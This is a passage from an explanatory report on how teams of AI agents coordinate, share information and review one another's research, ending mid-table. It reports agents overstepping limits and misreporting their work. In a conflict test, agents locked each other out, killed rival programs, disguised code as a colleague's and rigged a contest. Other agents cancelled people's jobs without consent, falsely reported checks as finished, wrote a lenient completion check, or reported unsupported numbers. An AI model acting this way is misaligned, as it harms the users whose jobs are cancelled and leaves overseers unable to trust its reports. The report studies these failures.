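Agents can also introduce errors when they combine their work. If two agents change the same lines of a file in different ways, Git reports a merge conflict and somebody has to decide which version to keep. If they change different lines, Git combines the changes without warning, even if the result doesn't work.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually affected the same code. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent assigned both features.

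Khatua and colleagues also tried larger teams on 46 of the tasks, and success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four. Success may have fallen partly because four agents have more features to get right. But if each agent's feature had the same independent chance of working, the rate would have fallen only to about 47%.

Messages between the agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly raise the success rate. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, and when the first message included a plan, the conflict rate was 29%, compared with 52% when it didn't. However, they often failed to agree on what the code should do. One pair divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values that both halves had to use.

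The researchers closely read 50 failed runs. The most common cause of failure (42%) was that an agent ignored what its partner had clearly said it was doing. In another 32%, the cause was that an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished, but the check was missing from the combined program. Its partner couldn't have found out earlier, because each agent could see only its own copy.

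Newer models have the same difficulty. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents 155 pairs of requests, each either contradictory or complementary. In a contradictory pair, the obvious solutions clash, but a single solution can satisfy both requests. For example, one person wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option of reverse order, so both agents rewrite the same sorting command. In a complementary pair, the two pieces of code must exchange data in the same format.

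The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests, over 85 of the pairs.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Tokens for contradictory pairs (one agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
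| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |

Six combinations of agent software and open models showed the same large drop when agents worked at the same time. Better individual work didn't close the gap either. When agents could run the official tests on their code, one agent solved 98% of the contradictory pairs of requests, but two agents working at the same time, each with the tests for its own request, solved 38%.

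Running two agents one after the other recovers most of the loss for about the same number of tokens. But it gives up the time that working in parallel would save, and it becomes impractical with a hundred agents.

When agents take turns, the second may overwrite the first one's work, which happened in 23% of handovers on contradictory pairs. Access to the history of edits raised the rate across all handovers from 15% to 30%. Judging from the records, agents seem to have compared the earlier edits with their own request, judged them to be failed attempts and replaced them. Without the history, they sometimes treated the same code as part of the program and built on it.

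*AgenticFlict* (2026), a collection of merge conflicts in changes that AI agents proposed on GitHub, shows that these conflicts also occur in ordinary software projects. Merge conflicts are at least visible, but in 53% of the failures on complementary pairs, the two halves merged cleanly and did not match in a name, a format or the way one part calls another.

By analogy, one research agent might save drug doses in milligrams while another writes analysis code that expects micrograms. The files would combine and the code would run, but every dose would be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Research agents probably overwrite each other's work too. For example, an agent might restore six samples that another agent had removed, not knowing they were contaminated. Recording the reason for each change might prevent this, but a log that shows only who changed what might encourage it.

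### Groups of 10 to 80 agents building a game

Anthropic tested much larger groups on a project whose parts depend on one another, a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Groups ranged from 10 to 80 agents, and each run lasted 12 hours. The researchers used five Claude models and three sets of instructions. The first set told the agents to form teams and work together, the second specified the teams, such as core programming and artistic direction, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

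Two measures describe how well a group coordinated. The first is the share of proposed changes that the group merged into the main copy by the end. A low share means agents spent effort on work the project never used.

The other measure, code sharing, shows how far agents worked on the same files. For one agent and one file, it is the proportion of the file that other agents wrote. The agent's overall score is an average across files, with more weight for files of which it wrote a larger part. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another. Others wrote 10% and 80%, so its score is

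$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.8}{0.9 + 0.2} \approx 0.23.$$

An agent that works only on its own files scores 0. Anthropic used the score of the median agent in each group.

Groups of 80 agents running the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because the median agent hardly edited anyone else's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a large share of their changes while also editing each other's files relatively often.

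Neither measure covers the quality of the games, which were all bad. They ran at unplayable speeds, and their interfaces were hard to understand. Naming a chief executive made little difference. Anthropic attributes the poor games to the models' lack of taste in this area, so the test doesn't show whether good coordination would improve work the models are better at.

A research team with a low merged share would presumably produce many analyses that never enter the shared dataset or the paper. A low level of sharing would be fine in the mouse-brain project, where each gene needs its own report. But in a paper whose methods, results and discussion have to agree, agents that never edit one another's sections could easily contradict one another.

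### Conflicting instructions

The agents building the game had a common goal. In a separate test, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert the same Python program, each into a different programming language. The agents didn't know about one another at the start. The researchers based the test on behaviour they had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

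All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs and disguised their own code as a colleague's. The runs then ended in one of four ways:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on how to resolve the conflict.
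- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while agents on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. But agents on the better models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, still locked the others out first in some runs, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce.

Many successful groups explained their instructions to one another, cleaned up the harmful code and asked a person to intervene. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

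In a shared research project, one scientist might tell her agent to remove outliers from a dataset while another tells his to keep every sample. The agents could keep undoing each other's changes, and a third agent's result would depend on when it read the file. This example is an inference from a programming test, but such a conflict requires only a shared file and two conflicting instructions. If the agents agreed to stop overwriting each other, the version they kept might still be wrong. Since the treatment of outliers can change a study's conclusion, the agents should ask the two scientists to decide.

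### A separate agent for each person

Requests can also compete without contradicting each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving a whole group of users, called a coordinator, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The comparison used 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings by personal assistants.

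Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, even when the agents could exchange messages. The table shows results for the first three settings as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Setting | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

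In the fourth setting, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. But when clinic patients gave all their information in a single call, teams built on some models did almost as well as the coordinator.

One agent can't always work for everyone. Mediratta and colleagues point out that a coordinator would have to collect every request before work could start, which would make it a bottleneck in a project with thousands of contributors. Paliskara and colleagues therefore also tried to improve the teams, and found that each setting needed a different remedy.

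The computing-budget test is the closest of these to a research project. Between 4 and 16 researchers each asked an agent to run a list of jobs overnight, and there weren't enough tokens for all the jobs. As the groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running the GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other researchers' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a laboratory that looked only at total output might not notice that one researcher's agent had cancelled another's simulation.

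A lead agent with no jobs of its own helped at every group size, even when it could only give advice. When the researchers told this agent to rank the jobs by value, the team beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not in groups of sixteen. The chief executive in the game made little difference, perhaps because "assign the work" is a vaguer duty than deciding which jobs matter most.

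In the merge queue, teams also failed to put the most valuable changes first. They reached 97% of the best possible result when every agent knew the priority order and a lead agent dropped the lowest-priority item, though with only five runs per scenario. Opus 5 agents that knew the order did about as well without a lead. The equivalent for a research group would be a ranked list of experiments that all the agents can read.

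At the clinic, agents had to move routine appointments to make room for urgent patients. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient in time after details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. But agents tended to offer a later date instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling agents to book the patient the same day, act on information from any caller and finish before ending the call raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95% and the Sonnet 5 team's to 92%. Both rates are higher than the coordinator's, but the coordinator worked without these instructions and might have improved with them too. In research, an agent might similarly notice a faulty instrument reading and leave it for someone else to correct.

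The personal assistants often acted too early. In at least 94% of runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent placing it had been sent the user's request, but the request was in that agent's context when it acted in only 47–67% of runs. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order worked no better than repeating the run. With Opus 5, 73% of previously failed runs succeeded when a program blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, compared with 46% when the runs were just repeated.

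A research team could apply the same rule to its final report, using software that rejects the report while the lead agent has unread messages. To stop lead agents from filing too soon, as some did in Shekkizhar's study, the software would also have to wait for outstanding replies, with a time limit in case a helper had crashed. Neither rule would help if the lead agent never asked the helper.

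## Agents that think alike

A team can pass on every message, merge every file correctly and still reach the wrong answer if all its members make the same mistake. This is especially likely when the agents are copies of one model. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software selects a token, usually with some randomness. Two copies with the same context draw from the same probabilities, so they may word their answers differently but tend to favour the same ideas and make the same errors. Giving the copies different instructions or documents changes the probabilities, but not what the copies learned in training.

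### What a vote is worth

Suppose three judges each have an 80% chance of being right about whether a gene helps barley survive drought. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.$$

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always make their errors on the same questions, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

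Copies of a model usually fall in between. Suppose they all give the same answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the other half. Three copies will then be right 84.8% of the time. Adding copies can improve accuracy only on the independent half, so even a thousand copies will be right only about 90% of the time, hardly better than three independent judges.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula. If each of $N$ agents is right with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' correctness, the share of agents that are right has a variance of

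$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right).$$

When $\rho = 0$, the variance shrinks towards zero as the team grows, so the majority vote of a large team is almost certainly right if $p$ is above one half. When $\rho$ is positive, the variance never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. The copies in the example have $\rho = 0.5$, so adding more of them never reduces the variance below half that of a single agent.

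Voting can still help, as it did in the debate data described earlier, but even different models often share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. That comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since a user may not know in advance which model is best. But at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so the vote rejected an available correct answer on about 14% of them. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

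### The same choice from many agents

Agents also often make the same choices when there is no right answer. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 18 of 30 agents in an early version of its game-building test gave their Git branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was told to work together and each create something impressive, over half the agents chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws scenes by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

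Agents that choose the same branch name do little harm, but identical choices can also exhaust a shared resource. When Anthropic's agents had to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A research team is more likely to waste effort on repeated ideas. *A Society of Researchers* cites a study in which only about 200 of 4,000 research ideas from language models (5%) were not duplicates. Software such as Co-Scientist's proximity agent can help filter out the repeats, but filtering can't add ideas that the model rarely generates.

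Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they'll have different histories and won't all run on the same model. Giving each agent a different item to work on should also help. In the mouse-brain project, each agent had its own gene and its own measurements, so the agents couldn't all pick the same topic. They could still have favoured the same kind of explanation for different genes.

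### When each agent holds part of the answer

Giving agents different information creates another problem, because they then have to pool it. Psychologists study this with **hidden-profile tasks**, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option and facts known to single members favour the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) used a task of this kind, in which four agents choose where to send people during an evacuation.

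| Destination | What all four agents know | What only one agent knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there, and hotels have supplies | Agent 1: the river is just below the bridge. Agent 2: a dam upstream is about to release water |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there, and it has shelter and volunteers | Agent 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel. Agent 4: a huge fire is blocking the truck |
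| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there, but a mudslide blocks the trails. The school is usable but lacks privacy | Nothing |

Judging only by the facts that all the agents have, North Hill looks worst. But the river and the dam together mean that the bridge will probably flood, and the truck and the fire suggest that the tunnel is impassable. The driveway to North Hill is then the only route left. Each private fact looks unimportant by itself, and the agent that has it doesn't know that the others don't.

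Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 such tasks. After discussion, groups of agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. People have the same weakness. On three of the tasks, human groups chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

The agents could combine the facts once they had them. When the researchers made every agent state all its information in the first round, accuracy with GPT-4.1 rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on a set of 18 tasks. The agents had failed because they settled on an option that the common facts supported before the private ones came up. The problem may be worse in larger groups. Discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although the groups had different tasks,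 and most group sizes were tested on only a few.

Anthropic ran a similar test with newer models. Groups of four discussed decisions such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then voted between two options. Across 400 episodes per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

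In the barley project, the helpers could miss a gene's link to heat in the same way if one had read about the link and only the other knew that the dry plants stood in the warmer room.

It isn't practical for agents to share everything they know when each has read sixty papers. Li and colleagues found a simpler method that worked almost as well. In two opening rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 80.0% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

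Appointing a dissenter was less reliable. On the three tasks used for this test, instructing one agent to oppose the others raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 23.3% to 49.2%, but cut that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups, which had been sharing information well, from 88.9% to 30.6%.

### Whom to believe

In the evacuation task, agents need to listen to a colleague that knows something the others don't. Anthropic also tested whether agents could recognise a colleague that shouldn't be believed. A listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take. It couldn't see the routes, so it relied on reports from four scouts, which were scripted programs with partly overlapping views. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody warned the listener, but because the scouts' views overlapped, a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

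Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even when one scout lied often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to a program that ignored the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

Anthropic concludes that no single level of scepticism can make agents both reject a lone false report and accept a lone true one. An agent that gives less weight to reports the others don't support will catch the lying scout sooner, but it will also dismiss the only agent that knows about the dam. If it trusts lone reports more, it will listen to that agent but also believe the liar. Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust conditional. A court, for instance, discounts testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protects a lone witness.

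When an agent weighs what other agents say, it could usefully consider whether they were in a position to know. If two scouts watched a road and saw no flood, their reports are evidence against a third scout who reports one, but three agents who never checked a dam provide no evidence about it. A team's shared record could help with this judgement if it listed what each agent had examined as well as what it concluded. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can evidently get better at both trusting and doubting other agents.

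### Why a community should divide its efforts

Philosophers of science studied the drawbacks of thinking alike long before language models existed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines that in 1787 the evidence slightly favoured the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, by 0.51 to 0.49, until one experiment reversed the figures in favour of Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry. If every chemist had followed the evidence perfectly, they would all have worked on phlogiston before the experiment and abandoned it afterwards. Kitcher calls such a community badly run, because some chemists should be working on each theory when the evidence is so evenly balanced.

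He works out when to divide a community with a simpler problem, finding the structure of a molecule. Suppose method 1 would succeed with probability $p_1$ if it had unlimited workers, and method 2 with the smaller probability $p_2$. With $n$ workers, the chance of success with method $i$ is $p_i(1-e^{-kn})$, where $k$ sets how quickly extra workers help. If only one of the methods can succeed, a community of $N$ workers has the best chance when the number using method 1 is

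$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}.$$

With 20 agents, $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.2$, the chance of success is 59% if every agent uses method 1. The formula assigns about 12 agents to method 1 and 8 to method 2, which raises the chance to 78%, because eight more agents would add little to a method that already has 12. With only three agents, all of them should use method 1.

Human communities get some of this variety from stubborn scientists. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when it seemed physically impossible. Copies of a model given the same evidence are more like Kitcher's perfectly rational chemists, and may all change their minds together.

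How researchers share their results also affects how long variety lasts. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), describes four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better. The new treatment is better, but both researchers who try it get mildly discouraging results, which has a 16% chance of happening. If all four share their results, the most optimistic one lowers her estimate to 0.46. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and since work on the old one provides no evidence about the new one, the mistake is permanent. If she had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

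Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Groups in a ring, where researchers saw only their neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than groups in which everyone saw all the results. These fully connected groups were much faster when they succeeded. In groups of six, about four times as many researchers switched treatments because of discouraging results in the fully connected network as in the most reliable one.

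In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman added that variety in the theories researchers pursue should be temporary. Either limited communication or strong initial opinions can keep a group working on a second theory long enough to test it properly. When both are present, the researchers may never agree, even after the evidence is clear.

Later work weakens the case for restricting communication. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found that the benefit depends on the model's parameters. It appears mainly when learning is hard because there are few researchers, the experiments are small and the treatments differ only slightly. In a 2025 review, Zollman himself describes the relationship between networks and belief as quite complex.

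The model is also harder to apply to copies of an agent, because Zollman's simulated researchers start with random opinions and copies may all start with the same one. If all four researchers had started at 0.49, nobody would have tried the new treatment, and restricting their communication would have changed nothing. Copies may need to be given different starting opinions before restricting communication can help.

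### Different models and different starting points

Using different models is the most obvious remedy, but its benefit may be shrinking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, which is a reason to mix developers. It was also higher between more accurate models, so the best models may be the least independent. The models were tested individually, so a research team that mixes models could do better or worse than these results suggest.

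Developers can also give each copy a different starting direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compared two teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that were looking for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. In one team, each agent began with a different broad research direction. In the other, the agents chose their own directions and soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training the model on its own output. The team with assigned directions improved faster and finished with a better result, but the study had only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

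A later test with more repetitions found no benefit. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train a small model to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety rules. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one idea shared by all five agents and some with five different ideas. The researchers ran each kind of team seven times.

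They sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured variety by entropy, which is 0 bits if every method belongs to one family and 3 bits if all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits, and teams that shared one started at 1.5. This difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams were near 0.4 bits in the second half of the runs. The final results were similar, but the teams that had no human idea did slightly better.

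Wen and colleagues assigned broad directions, while Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a detailed proposal and let them abandon it if another approach clearly worked better. The second study also used a newer model and a different problem. Assigning directions is therefore reasonable to try, but the test with more repeats gives no reason to rely on it.

Converging on one approach may be reasonable when experiments are quick. Each method in the second study took about half an hour to train, so agents could soon see which approach worked. On sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the agents' methods used the same basic technique. Across the ten problems, scores kept rising while the variety of methods stayed flat or fell slightly. Early agreement is probably more harmful in biology, where one misleading experiment may take weeks to repeat.

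Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tried rejecting any proposal that another model didn't rate as sufficiently surprising. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score with this filter and 23% without it. On power-seeking, the best method closed 41% with or without it. In a separate behavioural audit, the method found with the filter was much safer on power-seeking but worse on sycophancy. These results show that a filter can push agents towards unusual ideas, but with only one filtered run per problem, they don't show that those ideas are generally better.

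### Delayed sharing and designed institutions

Zollman's model suggests letting agents work separately for a while before they compare results. None of these studies tests such a delay. The closest evidence comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who removed their agents' shared forum. Without it, the best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, which suggests that learning from one another helped the agents more than converging hurt them. But the comparison used only one run with the forum and one without, and scores from repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this drop. In a trial described in the next section, agents crowded onto the same work when they could see one another's scores, so the kind of information they share may matter as much as the timing.

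Several researchers propose organising agents through institutions like those of human science. *A Society of Researchers* describes the most developed example, Research City, a deployment of about ten thousand agents. A few hundred are principal investigators, which each decide whether to answer a call for research. A panel of three judges scores each proposal for its method, value and boldness, and the best proposals receive grants of computing time. The investigators present their results at periodic conferences, which gives different approaches time to develop before everyone sees which is ahead.

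Research City also gives investigators different dispositions. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend existing results and sceptics try to refute them. The first two roles come from *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), which found in simulations that mavericks lead followers to produce more.

These arrangements haven't prevented convergence. The first call was only for better ways to do the initial training of language models, and the work soon converged on building a large model from a smaller trained one. The boldness judge's scores were about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other judges', so either bold proposals are rare or this judge is too strict. One laboratory of agents reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing, but others that tested the claim disagree. Nobody has yet compared Research City with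 unorganised agents on the same budget, but *A Society of Researchers* cites a smaller experiment in which 16 agents with review panels and reputations produced more novel and better findings than independent agents with the same budget.

Reputation could also reduce variety. If an early success makes the next grant easier to win, the population may keep funding the first approach that worked. *A Society of Researchers* suggests choosing by lottery among proposals near the funding cutoff, but leaves open how much of an applicant's record the judges should see.

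Competitions are another possibility. *MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) describes one, still only a proposal, in which agents from different organisations post their models, settings and scores on a shared board. When one agent reproduces another's result, both earn a reward. This gives agents a reason to document their work but also, as Oyama and colleagues acknowledge, a reason to collude. Even without collusion, one agent might reproduce another's result only because both make the same mistake.

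*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recommends choosing reviewers from different model families where possible and recording each reviewer's assessment before it sees the others. It also proposes placing matched populations of agents under different rules to test which work. Such an experiment could vary how long agents wait before sharing results while keeping the model, budget and starting ideas the same.

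## Agents reviewing one another's research

Reviewing agents will all miss an error that shows only in files none of them receives, even if the agents come from different model families. An agent may receive the manuscript alone, the manuscript with the experiment's output files, or both of these with the code, which it can run. The table gives examples from the barley project.

| What the reviewer compares | An error it can find | An error it can miss |
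|---|---|---|
| Text with text | The abstract names four genes and the results name three | A number that no analysis ever produced |
| Numbers with output files | The report gives one gene's result for another gene | Code that dropped six plants without a reason |
| Claims with code that it runs | The conclusion changes when the six plants go back in | The dry plants stood in a warmer room |

### Why the manuscript isn't enough

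A reviewer who has only the manuscript can look for contradictions, redo simple sums and look up the references. Looking up references can expose a lot, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports fake or incorrect ones in 72% of the papers by one coding agent, Kimi Code. But *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a text-only reviewer cannot detect a whole set of invented experiments if the agent describes them consistently. In a test called BadScientist, cited in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers, depending on the setup.

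In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured how much the extra material helps. They ran two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, and had a language model audit the runs for errors of method. These included data leakage, where test data gets into the training data, and post-hoc selection, where a system runs many experiments and reports those with the best test scores.

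Suppose a system tries 20 programs that all guess at random on 100 yes-or-no questions. The best will typically get about 59 right, and if a paper reports only that program, the result will look like a modest success. A reviewer with the logs would also see the scores of the other 19 programs.

The auditor classified 51% of the cases correctly when it had only the paper, hardly better than guessing, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2026 version of the study in which the figures are 53.7% and 81.5%.

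King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI-written reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Human referees also often work from the manuscript alone, and they take far longer than AI to read code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One wrote that a human reviewer would never have opened the raw code in which an AI had found a problem, and that if the AI was right, the paper's core data were wrong. Another thought an AI's criticism was correct but hadn't read enough of the code to be certain.

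### Tracing a number to its source

Agents often check their own results too leniently. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents, each working alone, to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in directions that scientists had proposed. An AI judge that could read all the files found that 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check. Among them, 90 didn't match their code and 85 reported numbers that contradicted the records.

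Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program scheduled them at only one. The model then wrote a completion check based on the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started. A second agent that started from the plan would have been more likely to notice the missing runs.

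Many of the wrong numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support, 47 of them of this kind. One paper gave a standard deviation as an average error, and another gave the old method's score as the new method's. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimate that about four in five unsupported numbers are of this kind.

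A program that only searches the files for a reported number will therefore pass most of the errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote one that also compares words. Let $C$ be the set of words around the number in the paper and $E$ the set of words that label a matching entry in the files. The entry's score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

Suppose the paper gives a figure for "mean root length, dry plants" and the same figure appears in an entry labelled "dry root length mean". The labels share four words out of five, so $s = 4/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{5}) = 0.8$. If the figure appears only in an entry labelled "step time", $s$ is 0. The program certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and exceeds the scores of ten slightly different numbers, which guards against coincidence.

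Annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. It certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also sound, so a missing certificate isn't evidence of an error. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, recognised nearly all the sound numbers but also approved 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program approved 7. When both approved a number, they were right in 51 cases out of 52. An agent reviewer can therefore use a simple program to settle the clear cases and focus on the others.

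The verdict on a whole paper depends heavily on the judge. In Lee and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and one of the nine contestants, and it passed 11 of its own 15 papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge a sample of 30 papers, it passed 12 of them, while the official judge had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for their lead.

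### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* reports the broadest trial of agents reviewing one another's research. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors released the preprint on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*. Ahmad and Schmidgall work at alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing scientific papers. Schmidgall and Moor (2025) had already built a smaller version, *AgentRxiv*, which let groups of agents upload reports to a shared server and retrieve one another's.

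*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a new trial that ran for twelve weeks from mid-August. It grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, with 936 agents in all. People in each laboratory provided the hardware, budget and research topics, but they weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

In the scientific community described by בליזובסקי (2026) in *936 סוכני בינה מלאכותית ניהלו קהילה מדעית משלהם במשך שלושה חודשים*, AI agents posted 936 studies to a shared preprint server and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. They attached code and data to their studies, and a shared ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Topics included machine learning, solar physics and checks of medical research. Most experiments trained or examined language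 models of at most 14 billion parameters, small enough for another agent to repeat the work.

The agents developed some useful habits that the organisers hadn't ordered. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected claims they hadn't yet published, 32 times in total. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

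Agents also recomputed the main findings of some studies from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the reported numbers came from real runs, but weaker evidence that the experiments were sound.

### Written objections and tests that run

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, the *Journal of Agent Research*, whose referees read only text. They wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

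Maier reports a test of these referees on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones, even though the agents had stated the limitation there. The agent that edited the journal wrote that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

The referees' objections correctly indicated whether a draft was broken or corrected in 17 of 32 cases (53%). This is close to the accuracy of Luo and colleagues' auditor when it had only the manuscript. An editor who rejected every draft that drew the objection would have turned away almost as many corrected papers as broken ones. The repeated objections may still have been good advice, since a limitation can be serious even if the author admits it.

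A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data the agents had deposited. In the barley project, for example, a referee might object that the result depends on leaving out six plants. The script would put those plants back, repeat the analysis and show whether the same genes still stood out.

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Overturned the main conclusion | Share |
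|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
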